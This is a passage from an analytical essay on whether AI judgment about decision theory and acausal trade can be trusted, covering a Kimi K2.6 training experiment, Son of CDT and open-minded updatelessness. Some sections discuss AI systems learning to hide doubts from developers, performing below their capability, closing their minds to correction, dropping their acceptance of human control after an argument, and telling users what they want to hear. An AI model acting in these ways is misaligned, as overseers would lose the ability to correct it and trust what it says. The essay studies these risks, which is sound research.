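| Always bad principles | 70% | 75.5% | 5.55 |

The results are very reassuring if people mainly fear sloppy reasoning, but irrelevant if they mainly fear bad principles. If they fear both equally, the AI looks just good enough to be worth waiting for. It would still fall short in the earlier case where people are 60% sure and an unsound deal loses 100, which requires about 87% accuracy.

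The calculation assumes that the AI will reason as well in practice as it did in the tests. The researchers ran every model at maximum effort, which is a sensible way to measure what a model can do. But Carlsmith worried that an AI might be capable of good philosophy without being disposed to do it, and tests at maximum effort cannot rule that out.

The index also measures only how well models judge other people's arguments, while a later AI would have to think of arguments that nobody has made yet. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing whether models can do this, in which one model writes a new critique of a position text and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of earlier critiques. They say these ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index. But the rating model learns its standards from the same experts, so it could give an original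 argument a low rating for being unlike anything they had praised.

They also plan to retire benchmarks that models have mastered and add new ones, which will require someone to rate harder arguments. In 2025, the experts took 5 to 15 minutes to rate each short text, and a few disagreements remained after hours of discussion. The experts may no longer agree with each other on arguments hard enough to separate the best models of 2027. In that case, the ceiling on measurable performance would fall as models improved.

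## How training shapes an AI's philosophical views

An AI could score near the maximum on every test of conceptual reasoning and still start from bad principles. Its principles come from training. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, and later use reinforcement learning. Neither stage rewards a model for holding the correct decision theory, because nobody can check which theory is correct. Models still come out of training with philosophical leanings, which their developers may not have chosen.

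### An experiment on Kimi K2.6

In the 2024 paper behind DTBench, Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning in a Newcomb-like situation would make a language model lean towards causal decision theory in general, even on abstract questions. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports a case where it did.

The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 prompts, each a disguised twin prisoner's dilemma. In one, two stallholders at a fair must separately decide whether to hold their price or slash it, and the model is told that the other stallholder is another instance of itself reading the same sheet. Some prompts offered a lone defector 10 points instead of the usual 2. None contained the words "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the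 puzzle.

At each training step, Kimi attempted every prompt 16 times, and the researchers adjusted the model according to how the attempts scored. They stopped after 70 steps, when its behaviour had settled. In a sample from the first step, Kimi noted that slashing its price would earn more whatever the other stallholder did. It held its price because it reasoned that an identical instance would reach the same decision, but by the end of training it was defecting.

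### Why the scoring favours defection

An answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15 answers in its group. If 8 of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator earns 1 point against each of the 7 other cooperators and loses 1 against each of the 8 defectors, so it scores −1/15, or about −0.07. A defector earns 2 points against each of the 8 cooperators and 0 against each of the 7 other defectors, so it scores 16/15, or about 1.07.

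| Cooperators in a group of 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | none present | 1 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |

Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. In every mixed group of 16 answers, a defector outscores a cooperator by 1.13, so training favors defection. If all 16 cooperate, their scores are equal and training favors none of them, but the first answer to defect scores 2 and is reinforced. Training ends with every answer defecting and scoring 0, although each would score 1 if all cooperated.

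One commenter thought that an algorithm must be badly broken if it lowers the average score. Others replied that reinforcement learning theory predicts this result. The trained model does better than the original against any fixed opponent. For example, against an opponent who cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating earns 0.8 on average and defecting earns 1.8. Each adjustment therefore improves the model assuming its copies stay as they are, just as a causal reasoner treats a twin's choice as fixed.

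Developers could instead score whole models. A model that always cooperated would average 1 point against its copies, and a model that always defected would average 0, so developers would keep the cooperating model. Decision theorists disagree about which comparison matters, and developers take a side when they pick a training algorithm, probably without thinking of it as a philosophical choice.

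Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out some of the theory in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), five years before the Kimi experiment. They studied environments where rewards depend on both the act the learner takes and its policy, meaning its probability of taking each act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the learner's probability of taking one box. For any given p, taking only the opaque box is worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 5 more. But the learner's overall average is 5 + 5p, which is highest if it always takes one box.

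The main theorem in "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" covers value-based learners, which estimate what each act yields and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no act would do better than the ones it selects, given that the learner follows it. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, so a learner that settles earns 5 instead of the 10 it would earn by always taking one box.

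The theorem requires the learner to keep trying every act, since one that stops exploring early could settle on taking one box. The theorem also allows for learners that never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts a traveller will choose. The best policy is to pick a city at random with equal odds. This policy is ratifiable, but a learner that always strongly favours one act cannot adopt it. The method used on Kimi also differs in that it adjusts the probabilities of answers directly instead of estimating the value of each act. Bell and colleagues left methods of that kind for later work.

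Something similar could happen outside puzzles. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, while other drivers cannot tell which. Careful driving looks better in this trial, where other drivers' expectations stay fixed. But once the company deploys careful cars widely, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, so they cut in front of them and some of the benefit disappears.

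### From conduct to stated beliefs

Rewarding Kimi for defecting made it defect, as expected, but it also made Kimi more likely to endorse CDT in the abstract, which was less predictable. When asked for its favourite decision theory 1,000 times, the trained model named CDT 3.4 times as often as the original had.

On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur about five times in a million. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT switched. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, 8 involved several parties, 7 predictors, and 3 a stag hunt (a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if others join in), while 3 were abstract.

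The trained model still answered just under 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, and the researchers could barely distinguish the slight decline from noise. People who relied on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which leaves out the attitude questions, would probably have missed the change in the model's views.

The new view also depended on the wording of the question. The trained model called it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma in 18 of 20 attempts, while the original model never did. But when asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum whose users mostly favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, neither model answered "yes" in 20 attempts. Since LessWrong users generally recommend cooperating, the trained model's two answers conflict. A consistency test like those in ACCoRD could catch this kind of conflict.

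The move towards CDT is odd, because an agent can defect in these games without accepting CDT. Suppose a model does not know how often it cooperates and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If it cooperates, the chance that its twin also cooperates is two thirds. EDT recommends cooperating only if that chance is at least three quarters, so here it recommends defecting. EDT also recommends defecting if the model knows its exact rate, because its choice then gives it no further evidence about its twin. EDT recommends cooperating if the model is sure that it always makes the same choice but does not know which.

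A commenter who prefers FDT suspected that FDT also recommends defecting in this training set-up, and guessed that Kimi moved towards CDT because CDT gives the more straightforward argument for defecting and because people associate CDT with defecting. If so, training rewarded an act and the model picked up the most familiar theory that recommends it.

The model's reasons may also follow from its verdicts. In an early run, the researchers told Kimi that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users, and asked whether this favoured EDT or CDT. The trained model chose CDT and dismissed the forum's users as amateurs. The original model made similar remarks when it chose CDT, but training raised the share of answers choosing CDT from 11.8% to 25.4%. The researchers found little sign of a more general hostility to LessWrong and concluded that the disdain probably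 came from the shift towards CDT. A later AI may be able to argue equally fluently for whichever view training left it with, which matters to anyone reading its arguments to decide whether to trust it.

### When nobody can see the outcome

Kimi's scores came from a payoff table. Developers could not score a model's decisions about acausal trade that way because they would never see the results, so they would have to rely on someone's estimate of what each decision was worth.

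*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyses agents that try to maximise the score an overseer gives them. The overseer uses a decision theory to estimate how good an act was, and the agent uses its own to choose acts that will score well. The agent's theory determines its behaviour if the overseer can see the outcome, such as how much money the agent won, but the overseer's theory determines it if the overseer sees only the act.

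Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 90% accurate and the overseer scoring the agent isn't told how much it won. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. A causal overseer scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever she thinks the opaque box contains. The agent's score depends only on its act, so evidential and causal agents alike will take one box under an evidential overseer and both boxes under a causal one.

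Oesterheld's example of a case where the overseer sees only the act is correlation with agents in distant parts of the world. Raters who accept evidential decision theory would reward a costly policy of helping such agents if they thought the correlation strong enough, while raters who accept causal decision theory would penalise it. A model would learn to recommend or reject the policy depending on which group trained it, and nothing that happened later would correct either group. People who then deferred to the model would be adopting its raters' decision theory, perhaps with better arguments for it.

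The analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already knows how the overseer works. A real model learns about its raters gradually and may generalise in unexpected ways, as Kimi did. But the basic problem doesn't depend on those details. If nobody can check a score against results, it can only reflect the judgment of whoever assigned it.

### What models absorb from text

Many current models lean away from CDT. The researchers who trained Kimi also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for their favourite theory, and both chose FDT in 100 of 100 attempts. The 2024 dataset paper found that models that did better on capability questions tended to agree more with EDT on attitude questions. The pattern has continued in later models. The correlation between ability and a preference against CDT is about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among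 OpenAI's.

More capable models tend to lean further towards EDT. This could mean that better reasoners see why CDT is wrong, or that stronger models are better at applying a bias that all models share. Oesterheld and colleagues examined the second possibility by comparing models that understood a given scenario equally well. Those with greater overall ability still leaned further towards EDT, so better understanding of the scenario does not fully explain the trend.

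A third possibility is that models absorb the opinions of people who write about decision theory online. The forum post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, whose title sums up models' answers to three well-known puzzles, suggests this as one explanation and gives LessWrong users as an example. Most decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey favoured two boxes, while LessWrong users overwhelmingly favoured one. A model's views could therefore depend on which group wrote more of its training text. Kimi's training changed its opinions considerably but barely changed its measured ability, which is a reason not to assume that ability explains opinions.

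The measurements are imperfect too. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's models, Cooper reviewed the questions on which the model did not fully side with EDT. Seventeen were ordinary attitude questions, but another 16 were confounded because a model could give the "CDT" answer without agreeing with CDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent follow CDT more than EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. The model answered "no" all four times, which counts towards CDT, but it may only have thought the matter too minor for a warning.

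One commenter on the Kimi experiment doubted that such questions reveal a model's real preferences. FDT is a niche subject, and the people who bring it up usually favor it, so a model might endorse FDT because it expects the user to like that answer. Its endorsement would then be weak evidence of how it would behave when it had something to trade.

### Alignment training and philosophical doubt

Wei Dai argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that training meant to make AI safe could also distort its philosophy. Philosophers have not settled the questions of metaethics, such as what values are and whether moral claims can be true, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about them. But some of the positions still open imply that an AI should not always serve human wishes. If there are objective moral truths, for example, an AI should presumably follow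 them when humans get them wrong. If an agent's real values are the ones it would hold after ideal reflection, an AI's real values may differ from any human's. An AI that gives these positions some credence cannot be certain that it is right to be aligned with humans.

Developers, however, want an AI that is reliably aligned, and Dai expects their training to penalise reasoning that weakens its commitment to alignment. The AI might adopt a strong form of moral anti-realism, under which its alignment could not be objectively mistaken. It might profess uncertainty about ethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, which would distort its reasoning about the values of AIs in general. It might recognise that certainty is unjustified and learn to hide its doubts. Dai sees a similar conflict in corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, because the humans correcting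 it will often be wrong about important matters.

Dai described this as a recent realisation, was unsure how much weight to give it, and offered no experiment to support it. Kimi's results make one step of the argument more plausible, since they show that rewarding a model's conduct can change the theory it professes, but nobody rewarded Kimi for suppressing doubts. The effects on acausal trade would be indirect. An AI trained to be certain that there are no moral facts might become just as certain that there are no facts about decision theory. It might also dismiss a sound argument for helping distant civilisations because accepting it would look disloyal to humans.

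A commenter replied that the conflict may depend on imagining a single AI with its own views and goals. Developers could instead build one system to do philosophical research, another to use that research to plan on people's behalf, and a third that follows instructions and isn't meant to be good at philosophy. The commenter was unsure whether the conflict would reappear. It might, because the planning system would still have to recognise good research.

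Dai's argument is also strongest against complete certainty. People can keep their promises while doubting that morality is objective, and an AI could accept human control as a sensible policy while keeping an open mind about why. But an argument might then persuade it to stop accepting that control. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses evolutionary debunking arguments, which could have this effect. They hold that natural selection shaped human moral beliefs for reproduction, which gives people reason to doubt that the beliefs are true. If these arguments are right, humans should revise their values drastically. Dale and Saad think that a system that became unaligned in response would probably be susceptible to other kinds of alignment failure. Developers would therefore have good reason to train the response away, but they would have trouble doing so without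 also discouraging an AI from following sound revisionary arguments.

### How much of this would persist

The researchers who trained Kimi stress that they made the effect as easy as possible to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train their products in environments that directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. Other multi-agent training may contain similar pressures, which would probably be weaker and noisier, but there may be far more of that training. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be. One of DTBench's developers, commenting on the experiment, said that current models lean away from CDT and took this as evidence that companies are not yet doing much of the relevant kind of training.

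Companies also have commercial reasons to reward cooperation among an AI's copies. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the twin 2, so if developers score each copy by the team's total, cooperating raises its score by 1 whatever the twin does. The forum post *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi-agent* proposes that such training can teach agents to give up their own scores for the group. One commenter on the Kimi experiment expected that training models to cooperate with their copies would push them towards EDT or FDT. But it might not, because a causal reasoner who cared about the team's total would cooperate too. Another commenter expected commercial pressure to fall well short of making AIs reason sensibly about evidential cooperation with distant agents, which earns companies nothing.

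The researchers suggest that developers might easily override an unwanted shift by training for the views they want, and propose that one team try to induce sympathy for CDT in realistic conditions while another tries to prevent it. Training for chosen views would help people who knew which theory they wanted, but Dai's case for deferral was that humans do not understand decision theory well enough to specify one. If developers trained an AI to endorse EDT, its endorsement would give them no new evidence that EDT is correct.

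Human opinions on acausal questions come from no more reliable a source than an AI's, since neither evolution nor upbringing selects for the right answer to Newcomb's problem. Anyone who rejects a later AI's judgment merely because training produced it would therefore have to reject the judgment of the humans who might decide instead. This argument gives no reason to think that the AI's starting points are better than ours.

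One advantage of an AI is that developers can repeat its training with changes. They could train several versions of a model with different texts, raters and reward schemes, and see which philosophical views stay the same. Kimi's opinion of CDT changed after 70 steps of training on a scoring rule that had no bearing on whether CDT is true. If a later AI's verdict on acausal trade changes as easily, people should give it little weight.

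## Whether reflection would correct an AI's starting assumptions

An AI that comes out of training with a mistaken view might still correct it by going back over the arguments, noticing where its opinions conflict, and revising them. Much of the hope for later AI judgment depends on this, since few people expect an AI's first opinions about acausal trade to be right. But an AI can only correct a mistake by some standard, and its standards also come from its training.

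### Concepts that define a mistake

DiGiovanni uses the term "wisdom concepts" for the subjects on which this problem is worst. They meet two conditions:

1. People's views on the subject help to define what counts as a catastrophic mistake.
2. There is no clear way to verify objectively that one view is more correct than another.

Decision theory is a wisdom concept because it affects whether a decision turns out to be a disaster, and experiments cannot settle which decision theory is correct. The toxicity of a chemical can also determine whether a decision is disastrous, but it is not a wisdom concept because experiments can measure it.

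DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with an admitted caricature. Two copies of an aligned AI, as capable as possible at tasks with objective feedback, have made humanity safe and now turn to acausal trade. They agree to do whatever is best for the values they serve, according to the most reasonable decision theory and credences. When one asks what that means, the other suggests asking copies of themselves. But they are the copies that humans left the question to.

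One copy then gives a credence of 0.213 that distant superintelligences who love making pointy shapes decide as it does. It trusts the principles behind this number because they have worked before. The other objects that those principles define what counts as "working". The first copy can cite its good forecasting scores, but it needs a further principle to show that they are relevant here. Finally, they consider idealising their developers' recorded views, and one asks what "idealising" means.

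More intelligence would not get the copies out of this circle. They must eventually accept a standard without further proof, and which one they accept depends on their initial attitudes. DiGiovanni therefore warns that leaving such concepts entirely to AI could be "garbage in, garbage out". The first AIs that people defer to need good initial attitudes, because these will shape their successors' decisions.

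DiGiovanni argues that even if an aligned AI has the right attitudes by definition, people can't observe alignment in that sense. They can see that an AI has not seized power and does well on checkable tasks, but they don't know whether it also shares the attitudes they would endorse on uncheckable questions. Kimi's training changed its opinion of CDT while barely changing its measured ability.

Deferring to a large population of copied human minds might be better, but it would not remove the difficulty. The outcome could depend on which humans were copied, and competition could favour some philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merit.

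### Three assumptions behind a bargain

One of DiGiovanni's examples concerns anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about what to infer from the fact that you exist and make the observations you do. Suppose an AI thinks two theories of the universe are equally plausible. If the first is true, its potential partners in evidential cooperation (ECL) care about music, and if the second is true, they care about the variety of species. The second universe also contains ten times as many civilisations in the AI's exact situation as the first.

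Some philosophers hold that you should favour theories on which more observers are in your situation. An AI that follows this rule raises its credence in the second theory to 10/11, or about 91%, and puts most of its effort into protecting species. An AI that ignores the number of observers stays at 50% and splits its effort. DiGiovanni notes that refusing to draw any anthropic inferences seems to conflict with ordinary science in a large universe, while the existing rules for drawing them also have strange implications. The AI could not use astronomical observations to decide which rule to follow, because what the observations show depends on the rule.

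Another example is the meaning of "deciding to do ECL". One follower of EDT may take it to mean performing a particular cooperative act, and another may take it to mean committing to cooperate with everyone who makes the same commitment. Suppose an AI gives up 4 units of value by cooperating and gains 10 if its partners cooperate too. If an isolated act raises the chance of their cooperating by only 20 percentage points, it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2. If the general commitment raises it by 80 points, it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 4 = +4. An AI could therefore accept EDT, estimate both correlations perfectly and still get the answer wrong because it misunderstood what it was deciding.

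In DiGiovanni's third example, an AI tries to guard against this kind of error by promising to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start. To make the promise precise, it defines the wise version as one with its present list of hypotheses and principles for assigning initial probabilities. Later it gives up Bayesian epistemology (the view that rational beliefs are probabilities revised in the light of evidence) and no longer thinks in terms of initial probabilities, but the promise still binds it to act as a Bayesian would.

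An AI unsure of its standards could try to hedge among them, but it would need a standard for hedging. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that concludes that ECL recommends one act under objective Bayesianism and a very different act under subjective Bayesianism. Objective Bayesianism holds that rationality constrains a reasoner's starting probabilities, while subjective Bayesianism allows much more freedom. To weigh the two recommendations, the AI must assign a probability to each view, and using either view's rules to do so would assume that view is correct.

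### A causal reasoner designs its successor

The clearest case of a starting assumption surviving self-improvement is an AI that follows CDT and can rewrite itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider the objection that humans needn't study decision theory because an intelligent system would want to fix its own faults. They agree that it would want to but argue that it would not reach a satisfactory theory.

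In one example, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) is about to be copied and then play a single prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate. The copy will inherit the change, so the rewrite causes both to cooperate and the agent gets 2 instead of 1. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, after which the agent no longer follows CDT.

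Now suppose the agent misses this chance and gets another one after the copying. Changing itself will no longer change the other player, so CDT recommends leaving things as they are. The copy reasons in the same way, and both defect and get 1. The agent's goals are the same at both times, and only what it can still cause has changed.

A CDT agent that foresees this will build a successor that keeps the causal viewpoint of the moment it was created, which decision theorists call "Son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that this successor acts as if it controls only those things that are both logically correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation.

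| Situation | Son of CDT | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor examines the successor once it exists | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Predictor examined the original CDT agent beforehand | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Distant civilisation reasons alike, with no causal contact | Keeps its resources | Helps, if the correlation is strong enough |

The exception in the second row is needed because the predictor may have already examined the original agent. In that case, the opaque box is full or empty before the successor exists. By causal reasoning, a successor that always takes one box would then give up the $1,000 in the transparent box and gain nothing.

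The same reasoning rules out acausal trade. If helping a distant civilisation means giving up 4 units, a CDT agent expects a successor that helps to end up 4 units worse off, because nothing the agent does now will cause the civilisation to help in return. This holds even if the civilisation will not decide for another billion years, as long as the agent cannot affect it. Oesterheld notes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that CDT's precommitments therefore do not lead to cooperation with agents elsewhere in the multiverse. He allows for a weaker form of cooperation if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, since versions of the agent that branch off later would inherit its commitment.

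Further rounds of self-improvement would not help. According to Arbital, every agent that Son of CDT builds treats the same original moment as special. An AI a thousand generations after the one that first rewrote itself could be much more intelligent and still refuse to trade, for the same reason its ancestor did.

Soares and Fallenstein show how costly this can be with a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an AI's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if sure that the AI would pay. The AI has time to rewrite itself so that it would refuse, and if the original code shows that it would do this, the researcher won't release the virus. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's prediction as something it can't affect. If it expects to be blackmailed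 anyway, it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it might pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it.

An agent that rewrites itself in this way adopts whichever decision theory it expects to work best by its current standards, rather than looking for the true one. If it expected a generous predictor to reward "alphabetical decision theory", it would adopt that. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons.

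Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT does better, because an FDT agent would not want to change its decision theory. They imagine a blackmailer whose letter demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. She sends it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter, because agents who refuse rarely receive such letters. If the blackmailer wrongly threatened 0.09% of those who refuse, refusing would cost $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she demands.

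They limit this claim of stability to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand, and say it holds as far as they know. They also concede that fairness is hard to define. For example, if someone punishes everyone who acts as an FDT agent would, the punishment depends only on conduct, yet FDT agents always lose.

### The causal theorist's defence

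A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, since they already grant that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to choose irrationally if somebody will reward it. Building a successor with that disposition is no different. If CDT is correct, an AI is also right to refuse to trade and keep its resources, even for a thousand generations, because helping the distant civilisation is a pure loss.

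So the example shows that an AI starting from CDT would have no reason of its own to move towards acausal trade, even if trade were the right choice, though it does not establish that such an AI would be wrong. Likewise, if CDT is correct, an AI starting from FDT would keep giving resources to strangers who give it nothing in return, and it would see no reason to stop.

Oesterheld would rather have an AI discover cooperation for itself than have humans program the terms, because humans may get the terms wrong and the AI could stop cooperating if it found no partners. But he says the main way to bring this about is to ensure the AI reasons with the right decision theory. The plan avoids many human errors, but not an error in choosing the decision theory.

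He also argues that a good decision theory would not make up for bad values. If many AIs all adopt the same compromise between their goals, its content still depends on the goals each AI had originally, so an AI with worthless goals would shift the whole compromise slightly towards those goals.

### Changing one's mind by argument

An AI could also abandon CDT because an argument persuaded it, without first calculating that the change would serve its goals. Philosophers change their minds this way, usually through some form of reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named. Carlsmith describes it as a back-and-forth between intuitions about cases and general principles. A thinker proposes a principle, tests it on cases, and then revises the principle or gives up an intuition, whichever seems less secure. The principle's simplicity and its own appeal also count. The aim is a set of views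 that fit together, although different people may end up endorsing different sets.

Suppose two AIs use this method on decision theory. Each gives a weight to three judgments and adopts the theory that saves the most weight:

| Judgment | First AI | Second AI | Theories that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | 3 | 4 | EDT, FDT |
| Smoke in the smoking lesion problem | 2 | 2 | CDT, FDT |
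| Hold fixed whatever your choice cannot cause | 4 | 3 | CDT |

For the first AI, CDT scores 6, FDT 5 and EDT 3. For the second, FDT scores 6, CDT 5 and EDT 4. The AIs differ by only one point on each of two judgments, but the first concludes that distant civilisations have nothing to offer it, while the second may spend heavily on them.

More thinking might lead the two AIs to agree. Suppose both consider the sale in which a causal reasoner keeps buying boxes that usually turn out to be empty, and both give a weight of 2 to the judgment that nobody should buy. FDT and EDT agree with this judgment, so the first AI now gives FDT a score of 7, while CDT still scores 6. Both AIs then accept FDT, and reflection has removed the effect of their different starting assumptions.

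But the first AI may not give the new case a weight of 2. It already strongly trusts the principle of holding fixed whatever a choice cannot cause, and by that principle a buyer who opens an empty box had a fair chance of profiting from the other one. It could reasonably give the case a weight of 0.5 and stay with CDT. A bad starting view can therefore persist through a lot of honest reflection, because the weight a thinker gives to new evidence depends on the views it already holds.

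An old objection to reflective equilibrium is that it produces coherence, which is not the same as truth. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it could be a mistake to build the method into the definition of good philosophy for AI, and cited several critics. One of them, Peter Singer, argued in 1974 that people's moral intuitions may be left over from discarded religions and outdated customs, so a theory's agreement with them is no reason to believe it. An AI's intuitions about Newcomb's problem may similarly be left over from its training data. If the same error runs through all its intuitions, they will fit together, and nothing will prompt the AI to revise them.

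Critics of reflective equilibrium usually propose starting from a few principles that seem self-evident and discarding any intuition that conflicts with them. This protects against prejudices about particular cases, but it makes the conclusions depend even more on the choice of principles. A causal theorist may find it self-evident that a choice should be judged by what it causes, while a committed evidential theorist finds the opposite nearly as obvious. Reflective equilibrium at least lets either of them discover that a favourite principle has intolerable consequences.

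### Doing philosophy in our way

So far, "a bad start" has meant one that leads away from the truth. But Carlsmith suspects that for some questions, such as whether people may use pigs in medical experiments, there may be no objectively correct way to do the philosophy. Different values lead to different answers, and so can different ways of extending the same values to a new case. People may still want their values extended in a particular way because it is, in some sense, "ours", though they may not be able to describe it.

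This is why he wants AI to do philosophy that is "human-like" rather than simply correct. He compares teaching it to bringing someone up in a culture. Ethics is the clearest case, but he expects this to apply to other kinds of philosophy.

If he is right, greater capability alone would not make an AI a better judge of these questions. For example, people ordinarily use the concept of "making a difference" for things they cause. An AI has to decide whether the concept also applies to the choice of a civilisation that merely matches its own. If it extended the concept in an unfamiliar way, it could commit people to bargains that they would reject however long they thought about them.

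Carlsmith points out that the stakes often shrink as a case becomes less clear. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer grid is alive, but the features that make this unclear also make the answer matter less. This doesn't seem to hold for acausal trade, where the doubt is whether a correlation counts at all, and the same resources are at stake either way.

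Carlsmith says that the AI should learn to reflect like a human or a group of humans, but not which ones. Academic decision theorists, who mostly favour two boxes, and LessWrong users, who mostly favour one, might each endorse their own view after reflecting in their own way. Another commenter on the essay remarked that human-like philosophies could be a very large set, since humans also produced the worldview of the Aztecs. An AI trained to reflect like "us" would reflect like the people who wrote and graded its examples.

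### Settling less now

Carlsmith replies that people need to take the next few steps well, which he says has always been the human situation. In his view, they don't need to solve such questions now, or even "meta-solve" them by becoming confident about the procedure that will eventually solve them.

Much of the apparent disagreement with DiGiovanni is about how much those next steps include. DiGiovanni asks only that people think enough about wisdom concepts, perhaps at a high level, to avoid starting AI off badly. This does not require solutions either, and DiGiovanni leaves open how much work it would take. Carlsmith's approach is safe as long as nobody makes an irrevocable commitment before better answers arrive. It is less clear that an AI's first attitudes will stay open to revision until then.

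His essay also suggests testing this by letting AIs reflect on their own philosophical views, and perhaps modify themselves inside a secure environment, and studying the results. Researchers could start one copy of a model with a leaning towards CDT and another with a leaning towards EDT, and see whether the gap between them shrinks. If the gap did not shrink, that would be strong evidence that the starting point matters, although the experiment would not show which copy was right.

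### Commitments that can improve

An AI could also make plans that allow for its own later improvement. This is difficult for updateless agents, which are otherwise well suited to acausal trade. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on tails. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. But the agent always judges its policy by the beliefs it started with. If it had never considered that a coin might be rigged, it would keep paying no matter how many times the coin landed tails.

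Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a remedy in *Open-minded updatelessness*. When their open-minded agent thinks of a possibility it had missed, it works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then follows the plan that would have been best then, given that probability. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its original plan.

Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent can predict her and moves first. If she is committed to always daring, a normal opponent foresees this and swerves, and she gets 0. If she would swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. A crazy opponent always dares, and if she dares too, they crash and she gets −10. If the opponent is crazy with probability p, always daring gives her an average of −10p, compared with −1 for swerving,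 so it is the better policy only if p is below one tenth.

Suppose Alice commits to always daring without having thought of crazy opponents. Then she sees her opponent dare, and the possibility occurs to her. If she decides that she should have given it a probability of one half, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so the open-minded Alice corrects her bad starting assumption mid-game and swerves.

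A normal opponent can take advantage of this. He knows that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, so he dares to make her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being stubborn. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent can both always follow the plan that is best by its improved beliefs and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best plan and accept the risk. In acausal trade, a partner that could predict an AI might likewise act to make the AI think of whichever considerations would lead it to give more.

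LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. This covers possibilities the agent had overlooked but does not by itself cover its principles for assigning probabilities, its values or its decision theory. Macé and colleagues list the principles and the values among their open questions. DiGiovanni suggests letting the agent adopt any refinement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse. But someone has to define "maximally wise", and a careless definition trapped the AI that had given up Bayesian epistemology.

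An AI might also not want to be that open. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent has a reason to close its mind if it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. Suppose an AI follows CDT and thinks there is a 30% chance that further reflection will convert it to EDT, after which it would spend 4 units on distant civilisations. By its current standards, staying open on this question means an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units and no benefit. It could rule out correction on decision theory while welcoming correction on everything else. To prevent this, its developers would have to make it open to changing its decision theory before it could rewrite itself.

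## What agreement among AI systems would show

Someone who doubts one AI's starting assumptions could ask other AIs. If AIs from rival companies all took the same view of acausal trade, that would look like confirmation, because companies working separately should not all make the same mistake. Many of today's models already agree on decision theory.

### What the models agree on

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from rival companies, both chose functional decision theory every time. An informal survey in early 2026 covered seven models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion problem, six chose to smoke and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer.

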